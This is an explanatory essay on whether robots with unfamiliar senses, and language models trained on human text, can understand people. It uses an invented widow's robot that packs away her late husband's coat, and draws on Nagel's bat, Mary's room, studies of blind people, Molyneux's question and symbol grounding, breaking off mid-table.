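# Could robots with unfamiliar senses understand humans, and would anyone notice if they did not?

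## What would it mean for a robot to understand a human being?

Robots can sense the world differently from people. An engineer can fit a machine with laser ranging, which measures distance by timing reflected light, or with a heat camera or radar, and leave out colour, smell and anything resembling pain. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have all asked, in different terms, whether a mind with one set of senses can understand a creature with another. The question matters in practice because companies now take orders for robots that will work in people's homes and act on what their owners tell them. A related question is whether anyone would notice if such a robot misunderstood.

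In an invented example, a widow has a home robot that senses by laser ranging, heat and touch, but cannot see colour or smell. She tells it to put away "things that don't matter" and corrects it for the first few days ("leave the kettle", "that box can go"). From her corrections, the robot learns to keep whatever people often handle. This rule suits its senses, because its heat camera can briefly detect the warmth a hand leaves on a cup or a book. For weeks the robot does well, boxing up old magazines and leaving out the reading glasses. Then it packs up her dead husband's coat, which has hung by the door for two years and which nobody touches.

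"Understand" covers at least four different abilities, and the robot has more of some than of others, so it is too simple to say that the robot did not understand her.

### Four meanings of "understand"

One meaning of understanding people is predicting what they do. The robot was fairly good at this. It could forecast which objects the widow would reach for, and it correctly forecast that she would not pick up the coat. But it failed to forecast how she would react to an empty hook. Someone could fix that by adding a single instruction never to move this coat, and the robot would then predict her better without understanding why she reacted as she did.

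Understanding could also mean matching people's concepts. A machine's concept matches a person's when both would sort things the same way, including things that neither has come across yet. The widow and the robot agreed about whether the magazines, the glasses and the kettle mattered, but disagreed about the coat. Their concepts of "matters" had never matched, though nothing in the first few weeks happened to reveal the difference. The robot's concept was "often handled", which anyone can grasp but which isn't what she meant.

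Another kind of understanding is grasping people's reasons and values, such as why the coat matters to her and how much. This doesn't require sharing those values, since a good con artist understands what his victims care about. A newly hired cleaner might easily pack the same coat, but once told "that was my husband's", she will also leave alone his pipe and the crossword he never finished. A robot told the same thing only adds the coat to a list of exceptions. It doesn't grasp the reason for the exception, so it can't infer that the pipe should be left alone too.

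The last meaning is knowing what another being's experience is like, such as what it is to grieve. Thomas Nagel was writing about this kind of understanding when he argued that people cannot know what it is like to be a bat. We cannot tell whether the robot has this understanding from what it does with the coat. A cleaner who has never lost anyone will still leave the coat on its hook once she knows whose it was, and a robot that could somehow grieve would still pack the coat if nobody had told it about the husband.

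In the coat case, the robot fails to grasp the widow's concepts and reasons, though it can partly predict what she will do. The question of experience remains open. The case is a little more complicated if she keeps the coat because it still smells of her husband, since her reason then involves something the robot cannot sense. The robot could learn, by being told, that people keep clothes for their smell. Whether being told is enough is one of the main disagreements about such machines.

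### What reaches the robot, and what it makes of it

The Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the word *Umwelt* for the surroundings in which an animal senses, lives and acts. He had a narrower word, *Merkwelt*, literally "note world", for the part of the world that a given creature can sense. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, applied the narrower word to machines. He preferred it because one can describe a Merkwelt without first deciding whether its owner is conscious. (Brooks was pretty sure that no robot built by then was.)

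The description is hard to get right for animals. A dog that ignores a sound may not hear it, or may hear it and not care, and a biologist has to devise experiments to tell which. It ought to be easy for robots, because somebody chose their parts. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and could list nearly everything an early Roomba sensed: bumps, drops in the floor, two types of infrared beam, its battery voltage, its charging contacts and a full dirt bin. An engineer can measure what it takes to change each reading and trace that reading through the wiring and code.

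Brooks expected later home robots to borrow mobile phone electronics, which would give them much stranger Merkwelten. A robot might recognise someone coming up behind it by detecting the Bluetooth signal from their watch. It might also use infrared cameras to see where a person had recently been sitting. Dina Katabi's group at MIT had already detected people's breathing and heart rate from how their bodies disturb ordinary WiFi.

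Brooks argued that a robot's makers can see clearly how its sensors are wired, but lose that clear view once the robot learns how to process the signals. His example was an experiment that Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had run on an image classifier of that period. They generated pictures from random equations and looked for equations whose pictures raised the classifier's score for some label, say "guitar", very slightly above zero. They crossed those equations, kept the best offspring, and repeated this for hundreds or thousands of generations. The classifier eventually assigned labels with more than 99% confidence to pictures, many of which look like static to a person. Brooks concluded that robots will have optical illusions very different from human ones.

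A designer can therefore know exactly what data a robot's sensors receive without knowing how the robot interprets it. In the coat example, an engineer could print every temperature the heat camera recorded that month, but the printout would not contain the rule "keep what people handle".

### How robots sense in late 2026

Actual home robots have less exotic senses than those in the example, and mostly rely on colour cameras. According to *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026), Figure's humanoid has cameras in its head and palms, fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, and proprioception, a sense of its own body's position. 1X's home robot, NEO, can see and hear, and its hands have touch sensing and force control. However, Vargas (2026) cautioned in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

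What these machines make of an instruction comes largely from language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The usual design is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written or spoken request and puts out movements. Laboratories attach the language part in different ways:

- Google DeepMind uses two models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that talks with people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model carries the steps out. The reasoning model is an adaptation of a general-purpose one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind (2026) lists its inputs as text, images, video and audio. A smaller model for running on the robot itself, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) sets out, takes text,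 images and body position in the form of numbers.
- Figure stacks three layers. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and the language. System 1 turns its output and the sensor readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second, and System 0 keeps the body balanced at 1,000 times a second.
- NEO has a built-in language model for conversation, as Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced at its launch. 1X also connects the robot's movement model to a language model running elsewhere, which predicts from the owner's voice and the conversation so far what the owner intends.

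None of these lists has a slot for heat or radar. Researchers who want to add such a modality, meaning a channel of sensing, generally turn its readings into pictures first. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MuseVLA*, did this in steps. Given the request "Pick up the hot mug", their model picks a sensor (heat) and names a target ("the mugs"). A separate program finds the mugs in the camera image. The system then builds a new image by the formula

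m = M ⊙ s + (1 − M) ⊙ o

where o is the colour photograph, s is the heat map lined up with it, M is a mask with the value 1 on the mugs and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result, m, is an ordinary photograph in which the heat map covers the mugs. Averaged over tasks with heat, sound and radar, the robot succeeded in 76.4% of trials by the paper's main results table (the abstract gives 80.6%). A version that received raw sensor maps managed 33.3%, and one with only the colour camera 22.2%.

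Some of the training material involved no heat. Liu and colleagues took existing colour videos, added the word "hot" to the instruction, and painted a patch of colour, such as yellow, over the object. Other groups have made similar choices. *OmniVLA* (2025) converts radar and sound into image-like maps, so that a robot can open whichever closed box has something in it or dig out a phone ringing under clothes. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a robot picks out the hot or the cold water bottle using the heat camera's default false colours, and its developers trained only the parts that lead from the vision-language model to movement.

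A robot of this type has an unfamiliar sense in its hardware, but its network receives heat as colour in a photograph, a format that people devised for human eyes. It therefore differs from the creature with alien senses that philosophers like to imagine. Converting heat into a picture presumably also discards whatever the sensor registers that does not fit the format, so the language model cannot use it.

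The coat robot, which tidies well for weeks, is also more competent than anything on sale. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows its robots tidying a sitting room, and its *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows them hanging up clothes, but these are the company's own demonstrations. Epoch AI, a research institute, advises against assuming that a skill transfers to new settings unless someone has explicitly shown that it does. Figure has since tried its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported in September 2026 that, by Figure's own count, the robots completed 56% of the trials.

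### With and without human text

Imagine two robots with the same lasers, heat camera and touch sensors. One has learned only from what its own sensors recorded. The other also contains a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

Many people have written about the bereaved keeping clothes, so the robot with the language model could probably explain why a widow might leave a coat on its hook for years. The sensor-only robot could learn this only by watching the one widow it lives with, and she does nothing with the coat. This is a big difference, but the two robots may still treat the coat the same way. No laser or heat reading shows that a coat belonged to a dead man, so the robot with the language model may know why widows keep such coats and fail to realise that this is one of them. Or the knowledge may affect only the part of the robot that talks, and not the part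 that decides what goes in the box.

Many arguments about minds with strange senses rest on the unstated assumption that the robot learns only from its sensors. They need to be revised for a robot that has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, and they may fail even then. Other doubts apply most strongly to this second robot. One is the symbol grounding problem, the question of what links a word to the things it stands for when a system has learned the word from other words.

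A real robot can have some parts that work with words and others that don't. Figure's System 0 handles joint positions and body motion and takes no words as input, but even it learned from people, through over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Figure also pays people to film themselves working and trains models on the videos. *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million uploads. In trials in unfamiliar homes, a model trained with these videos completed 56% of the tasks, compared with 9% for a model trained without them.

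A learning robot with no human inheritance of any sort is hard to find on the market. The closest example is perhaps an early Roomba, which did not learn. The sensor-only robot is therefore mostly a thought experiment at present, but it is useful because it lets us ask what the senses alone contribute.

### Gaps that nobody notices

A communication gap is a difference between what one party means and what the other understands. An unnoticed gap is one that neither party has detected, usually because the exchange still seems to work.

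An ordinary error is different. If the robot drops a glass, it and its owner had the same goal, and the glass on the floor shows that the robot failed. Errors like that can come from bad assumptions and still be easy to find. Brooks gives an example from the first Roombas. iRobot's engineers tested them in a model apartment, where the dirt bin never came close to filling up in one cleaning, so they had the machine stop when the bin was full. In customers' homes, the Roombas drove under beds where nobody had cleaned for a long time, filled up and stopped, and the owners had to crawl in after them. The engineers had been wrong about how dirty people's homes were, and they soon heard about the problem.

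The gap between what the widow meant and what her robot understood opened on the day the robot settled on its rule, weeks before the error. During those weeks, she took every tidy room as evidence that the robot knew what she meant, and the robot took her silence as confirmation of its rule. If there had been no coat, the gap might have lasted for years without causing any error.

The difference in what the widow and the robot mean by "matters" could even persist after she notices a mistake. Suppose she finds the coat in a box, assumes that the robot has malfunctioned, hangs the coat up again and tells the robot never to touch it. The coat is now safe, but the same difference could still lead to a mistake with the pipe.

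Current safeguards mostly deal with problems that somebody can already see. 1X lets owners book a human expert to guide NEO through a chore it doesn't know. According to Parada, Google DeepMind's new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, partly measures whether a robot's reasoning model asks for human help when it is uncertain. Both are sensible, but it isn't clear that either would have saved the coat, because the robot already knew how to tidy and its own rule left little doubt about an object nobody had touched in two years.

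## What can a mind know of an experience it cannot have?

If the widow keeps the coat because it still smells of her husband, her robot, which cannot smell, has to learn her reason secondhand. People are in a similar position with other animals, and philosophers have argued about this for fifty years. They have mostly discussed the last of the four meanings of understanding, knowing what another being's experience is like. But some of their claims also imply that a creature without a sense cannot fully share the concepts of creatures that have it. Psychologists have tested a similar claim by studying people born blind.

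### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) said that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be that creature. He chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that mammals have experiences, but most bats find their way by a sense that people seem to lack. They make high-frequency shrieks and use the echoes to perceive the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of things.

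Nagel thought that we could not imagine "what it is like for a bat to be a bat". Imagination works with material from our own experience, and he thought that no adding, subtracting or modifying would turn that material into the experience of sonar. Someone can picture having webbed arms and bad eyesight, catching insects in their mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic, but Nagel objected that they would learn only how it would be for a person to behave like a bat.

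We can therefore describe a bat's experience only in outline. We can say that sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats probably feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. We also believe that each of these experiences has a specific character for the bat, which we cannot conceive. Nagel concluded that facts about experience belong to a point of view, by which he meant a type that similar creatures share, not something private to each individual. One person can often say correctly what another is feeling, but people succeed less the more a creature differs from them.

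Nagel used the bat as a step in a larger argument about mind and body. Science gets closer to the real nature of lightning by relying less on how lightning looks to people. Nagel argued that doing the same with an experience takes us further from what we wanted to explain, because an experience is how it seems to the subject having it. He thought that nobody yet understood how physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is physical, could be true, but he didn't infer that it was false.

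Nagel later objected when Ristau read *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* as claiming that we can know nothing about a bat's experience. He called this a serious misrepresentation, though many readers remember the paper that way. He wanted science to widen its methods, and in the anniversary edition he also rejected the idea that he had put consciousness beyond science (Nagel, 2024).

The step about imagination is probably the easiest to attack, and Nagel partly conceded it in a footnote. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and listening to the echoes. Nagel wrote that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's much finer sonar is like. Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon later argued that sighted people use echoes too, mostly without realising it. So access to another creature's experience comes in degrees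 and depends on which senses the two share. A robot with touch sensors would have a better basis for imagining human touch than a robot without them.

### The robot as the investigator

Nagel also reversed the argument. He imagined intelligent bats or Martians trying to form a conception of what it is like to be human. The structure of their minds might make this impossible, and they might decide that only a few general labels, such as "perception" and "appetite", apply to us. We know they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing more specific to know, because we know what it is like to be us.

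The widow's robot, in the Martians' position, could record that her breathing changes when she passes the hook and label this with a general term such as "distress". By Nagel's reasoning, the label would be accurate but would leave out almost everything about her grief.

Nagel made a stronger claim with another example, a Martian scientist who had no understanding of vision. The scientist could work out the physics of rainbows, lightning and clouds, but would never understand the human *concepts* of them or the place they have in our experience. Similarly, the robot could list every compound that the coat's wool gives off, and even recognise which ones came from the husband, but on this view it would still lack the widow's concept of his smell.

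The reversal isn't perfectly symmetrical. Nagel's Martians can at least try to extrapolate from their own experiences, but a robot may have none, in which case the argument would apply to it more strongly. But a robot that contains a language model has an enormous amount of human testimony, while Nagel's Martian studies us from outside, by looking at brains and weather. Nagel said little about how much one could learn from testimony.

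At the end of the paper, he proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that beings who cannot have them could at least partly understand. He thought one might begin by developing concepts to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He expected this approach to reach "a blank wall eventually", but to get much further than anything available then. He saw little use in comparisons between senses, such as saying that red is like the sound of a trumpet, and thought the structure of perception was more promising.

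Colour is an example of what he may have had in mind. Someone blind from birth can still learn that orange lies between red and yellow, that red shades gradually into orange but never directly into green, and that a colour can be pale or deep without changing its hue. Someone writing a similar account of smell for the widow's robot might mention that people stop noticing a smell they live with, that a smell on cloth fades over months, and that catching it again can suddenly bring back memories of a person. The robot would need to know that last fact to leave the coat alone, and people can simply write it down.

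Even the trumpet comparisons may convey a little more than Nagel allowed. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They must have picked up at least part of this association without seeing either colour. But knowing that red is considered heavy is very different from knowing how red looks.

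### Mary leaves her room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a thought experiment about a scientist called Mary. She has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and studied the world through a black-and-white television. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including the wavelengths, the cells in the eye, what happens in the brain, and why people then say "the sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

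Jackson argued that when Mary first sees red, she learns what it is like to see it. She already knew all the physical facts, so he concluded that she has learned a fact that is not physical, and that physicalism is false. Jackson went further than Nagel, who had said only that physicalism was hard to understand.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities rather than knowledge of a new fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine red things she has never seen, and recognise the colour when she sees it again. Similarly, someone who has read every book about swimming still gains something new by getting into the water, but nobody thinks the books left out a fact. Lessons don't usually produce abilities like these, which is why Mary's books could not give them to her.

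Earl Conee pointed out a weakness in this reply in the 1990s. Suppose that Mary cannot imagine colours. While she stares at the tomato, she surely knows what it is like to see red, even if she cannot picture the colour once she looks away. If so, someone can know what an experience is like without being able to imagine it. Jackson later gave up his conclusion and became a physicalist, though many philosophers still defend the argument.

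If Jackson's original argument works, a robot that cannot smell is missing information about the widow that no amount of text will supply. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, the robot could have all the information and lack only certain skills. A gas sensor might substitute for some of these skills, for example by letting the robot recognise the husband's scent on another garment, even if it could not imagine the smell. Mary is better off than the robot in one respect, because she has normal eyes and a normal visual system and only needs to leave her room to see colour.

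### Dennett and Akins

Daniel Dennett rejected both thought experiments. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he argued that anything interesting or theoretically important about a bat's experience is open to outside observation. Sonar has a limited range, for example, so we already know that a bat has no sonar experience of an object far across a field. We could learn more of this kind from further experiments, and Dennett saw no reason to think they would miss anything important.

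He treated Mary the same way. In his version, her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. Mary isn't fooled, because she knows every physical fact, including how a blue thing and a yellow thing would each affect her nervous system, so she can tell from her reactions that the banana is blue. Dennett said readers assume she would be surprised because they imagine someone who knows a lot about colour and forget that she is supposed to know everything.

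In a 1993 paper, Kathleen Akins reviewed what physiologists had learned about how bats process echoes. She objected that many questions about bats' experience seem unanswerable only because the neuroscience is unfinished. For instance, researchers did not yet know what several patterns of activity in the bat's cortex were for. Until they did, she thought, nobody could justifiably say which questions the science would fail to answer.

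Nagel can accept much of this. The range of sonar is a structural feature, and his objective phenomenology was meant to describe such features. In the later reply he described new findings about bats' experiences as the sort of result he had hoped for. He and Dennett disagree about whether anything remains once we have answered all the questions of that kind. It is hard to see what experiment could decide this, since both sides expect the same observations.

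However, Akins's advice seems right for the other three meanings of understanding. We can find out by observation whether someone without a sense can predict people who have it, match their concepts or follow their reasons.

### What blind people know about seeing

John Locke argued in 1690 that no explanation could make a blind man understand light and colour. Such a man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" meant the flower's texture. No one would notice his mistake, since he would still use the word correctly.

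Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman tested something close to this in *Language and Experience* (1985), a long study of blind children, mainly of one girl, Kelli. When an experimenter told Kelli, at about three, to "look up", she raised her hands and kept her head still. Blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards. When Kelli was told to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it. When she was then allowed to look, she explored it all over with her hands. She had worked out that looking means using one's main sense to find out about something, and she applied the word to her own main sense, touch.

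Kelli also understood that other people's looking was different from hers. At four, she knew that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She knew that grass was green, milk was white and her dog was golden, and she hadn't made Locke's marigold mistake. This evidence comes mainly from one child, though, whose parents and experimenters talked to her a great deal.

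Later studies of adults had similar results. Blind adults judge staring to be intense and prolonged and peeking to be brief, and they distinguish a flash from a glow much as sighted people do. They also know that red and orange are more similar to each other than either is to blue. So they have learned, through ordinary conversation and reading, a good part of the structure that Nagel wanted an objective phenomenology to describe.

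If "understanding the concept of lightning" means using the concept and reasoning about it as other people do, then Nagel's claim about his Martian is too strong, or at least it doesn't hold for a sightless creature that can talk to us. These results don't affect his claim if understanding means picturing lightning.

### Furry hippos and black polar bears

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested whether blind people learn such things from what sighted people tell them. They studied 20 people blind from birth, 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and a further sighted group of 35. Participants got cards with animals' names in Braille or print. They put animals in order of size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

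If blind people mostly remember descriptions, they should do best on whatever is easiest to describe. The researchers measured this by asking sighted participants to label their piles and then calculating

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the total number of words given and nᵢ is the number of times people used each different word. D is the chance that two words drawn at random from the labels are the same, so it is 1 if everybody says the same thing and 0 if no two people do. To compare the groups, they worked out how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, and correlated the results.

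| Sorted by | Ease of description (D) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The results were the opposite of the prediction. Sighted people described their colour piles in a word or two and mostly agreed on the words, yet blind people differed from them most on colour. Several blind participants sorted by shape much as sighted people did, but none did so for colour.

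Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. For example, they can infer that a robin has wings and feathers because it is a bird. This works well for shape and fairly well for skin, but it fails for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

Blind participants' mistakes suggest that they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 45% said so of rhinos, which is a sensible inference about a land mammal. Such inferences were sometimes more accurate than judgments based on sight. 55% of blind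 participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while 75% of sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too small to see easily.

The argument against learning from description overlooks that a fact can be easy to state and still hardly ever come up. People seldom mention that a crow is black, for example. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a published reply, draws on film and television subtitles to argue for the claim in its title. If this is right, blind people may do badly on animal colours because they have rarely heard them mentioned, and the colour result is weak evidence of how well they learn from what they do hear. The furry hippos are still good evidence that blind people infer, since presumably nobody told them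 that hippos are furry.

In a second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people to find out whether blind people understand why things have colours. The blind group again did poorly on plain facts. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of them gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while practically all the sighted participants did.

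Blind and sighted participants agreed much more closely about how colour works. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups thought this likely for two strawberries or two stop signs and unlikely for two books or two cars. The researchers then described an imaginary island with objects that nobody could have heard of, such as a green gem used for power and a yellow device that sprays chemicals in the home. Both groups again expected natural things of the same kind to share a colour, and likewise objects whose colour serves a purpose. There was no statistically reliable difference between the two groups' ratings of the invented objects.

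Their explanations were similar too. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and about a quarter to visibility. Some blind participants had a good explanation for the wrong colour. Rosen, in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, mentions people who thought polar bears are black to absorb heat.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects would have. The objects were paired by similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Individual blind participants' answers correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave higher numbers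 for objects that need to be colourful. Sighted people often referred to a book they owned, while one blind participant reasoned that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

This is close to the third meaning of understanding, grasping people's reasons. The blind participant has never seen a colour but knows what people want from colours, and can apply that knowledge to a book nobody has described. The coat robot had a list of exceptions but no equivalent knowledge.

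However, knowing a fact about colour doesn't guarantee using it. In earlier work that Kim and colleagues discuss, blind people who could correctly say that bananas are yellow still relied less on colour than sighted people when judging which things were similar. The robot with a language model might similarly make too little use of what it has read about widows.

Errors like the furry hippo can also last a long time. Hardly anything a person does depends on whether hippos have fur, so a blind adult who thinks they do may never learn that they don't, and sighted friends have no reason to ask. Because the belief is reasonable for someone who knows about mammals, it fits everything else the person says.

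### Molyneux's question

Suppose a man born blind can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? The Irish scientist William Molyneux put this question to Locke, who printed it in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Both men answered no, because the man would not yet have learned to connect how things feel with how they look. Leibniz answered yes, provided the man knew that the two shapes were in front of him. Leibniz thought the man could then work out which was which by reason, since a cube has eight corners and a sphere has none.

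In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Richard Held and colleagues tested a version of the question with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth because of cataracts or damaged corneas. Within two days of eye surgery, the patients examined a toy-like block and then had to pick the same block out of a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the first block and the pair, and 92% of the time when they saw both. When they felt the first block and then had to find it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing.

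So the answer to Molyneux's question seems to be no, at least at first. But the researchers retested three of the patients, without having trained them, and found large improvements, in one case after only five days.

The experiment had a tiny sample, and the philosopher John Schwenkler gave another reason to doubt that it settles the matter. Patients could pass the sight-only test by matching flat patterns of edges and shading, without seeing the blocks as solid shapes. If they did, they failed to match sight with touch because they couldn't yet see shapes properly, whereas Molyneux asked about somebody who can.

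On either reading, the patients knew a great deal about the blocks through one sense and could not immediately use that knowledge in another. They needed some experience to link sight and touch even for shape, which both senses detect. A robot's designer should therefore not assume that a robot that has read about warm hands will connect those words with the pale blur on its heat camera. MuseVLA's developers built that link in manually. The patients formed theirs within days, but they had human brains and could look at and hold the same objects.

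### Why a robot is worse placed than a blind person

Studies show that blind people can learn a lot about colour without seeing it, but they share every other sense with the sighted people they learn from. Their success therefore may not show that a machine could learn about smell or pain in the same way. Blind people know shape, size and texture by touch, so when a sighted person says that something is round, both know what that means. Locke used this to explain why a blind man could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description but not its colour. Kim and colleagues admitted that their results couldn't rule out his explanation.

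Blind people also have human bodies, so they get hungry and tired, and they know what it is to want something or to be hurt. The inferences they made so well depend on this experience. A blind person who works out that a children's book must be colourful has been a child, and needs to know what boredom and delight are, or at least how they affect people. Hauptman and colleagues noted that a language model they tested alongside their participants, unlike a blind person, also lacked touch, hearing and smell.

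Upbringing is another difference. Kelli learned what "look" meant from people who handed her things, asked her to show them things and corrected her when she misunderstood. A blind adult has had decades of such exchanges, while the widow's robot has had a few days of instructions such as "leave the kettle".

The robot does have some advantages. It may well have a colour camera, and a language model has been trained on more descriptions of smells than any person could read. It also needn't infer everything from categories if its owner is willing to answer questions. Pain, hunger, illness and growing old are harder cases for such a machine than colour, and they affect almost everything people care about. No study of blind people can show how much a mind could learn about them secondhand, because every participant had a human body and already knew about them.

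## What do machines trained on human language know about the human senses?

Language models are a better test than blind people of how much anyone could learn about the senses from words alone. Early models learned only from text and had never smelled, touched or eaten anything. Researchers have compared what such models know about the senses with what people know, but some philosophers doubt that a language model's words are about anything.

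### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A person who knows no Chinese could look up one string of characters, find another, and look that up too, without ever learning that any of them stands for horses or rain. Harnad thought the computer programs of his day were in this position. People could interpret a program's symbols, but the meaning was "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol could mean something without a person to interpret it.

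Harnad's answer was that some words need a direct link to the senses. He thought two kinds of inner representation could provide it. An iconic representation is a sort of copy of what reaches the sense organs, such as the shape a horse projects onto the eye. A categorical representation keeps only the features that horses have in common, which makes it possible to tell horses from cows. Words linked to the senses in this way can then be used to define others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a striped horse, will probably recognise the first zebra they see. On this view, the widow's robot has a serious problem with smell, because none of its smell words is linked to a sense. It can only define words like "musty" and "stale" in terms of each other.

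Another answer is that much of a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words. A language model learns these relations by turning each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector, and adjusting the numbers to get better at predicting the next word. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. How people talk about colours depends partly on how colours look, so the vectors reflect some of the similarities and differences between colours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, a text-only model, the red, green and blue values of some named colours, and it did well when asked for the values of others.

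But relations among words can't fully determine what the words refer to. A learner who knew every sentence about left and right but had never seen or felt either couldn't tell which direction "left" stands for, because swapping the two directions in the world would leave all the relations among the words unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that indefinitely many networks of relations are coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world.

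They don't think adding senses automatically solves this. A sensory link connects a word to an inner image, but it doesn't explain what makes the image an image *of* anything. They imagine an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth. A network that learned to predict these recordings would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does.

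Coelho Mollo and Millière instead set two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through evolution or learning. They think anything with a meaning must be capable of error, and a state without a function could not be wrong. A language model could meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text had seen horses and smelled coats. Training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people rate highly, could then give its states the function of tracking facts. This is also their reply to a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to answer telegrams without knowing what any of the words stand for.

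The dispute continues. Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), still held that language models completely lack the sensory and motor links that connect people's words to things, and suggested that some of their coherence comes from constraints in human language itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière have not solved the problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a successful link to the world is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. (Coelho Mollo and Millière had said that they were not claiming it was.)

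A word can refer to something its user knows little about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. So the robot's word "smell" might refer to smells even if the robot knew almost nothing about them. Experiments can test how much it knows, for example by comparing systems with and without sensory links. Ellie Pavlick wrote in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) that if such systems show no measurable difference in their concepts, there is little reason to think the links matter for the question at hand.

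### Rating 4,442 words

Early results were encouraging. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge the similarity between pairs of colours, tastes, consonants, musical timbres, pitches and loudness levels. The models' judgments correlated with people's in all six cases, and reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. Marjieh and colleagues treated these results as a lower bound on how much information about perception one can extract from language. For colours, though, the models received web colour codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers, so they could have judged similarity partly by comparing those numbers.

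A larger study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found clearer limits. It compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with published ratings from thousands of people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Some questions, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how easy it is to imagine, did not mention the senses. Others asked how much a person experiences something, such as a flower, by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

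People disagree about such things too, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less. The six senses include interoception, the sense of inner states such as hunger.

| Model | Not about the senses (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
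|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

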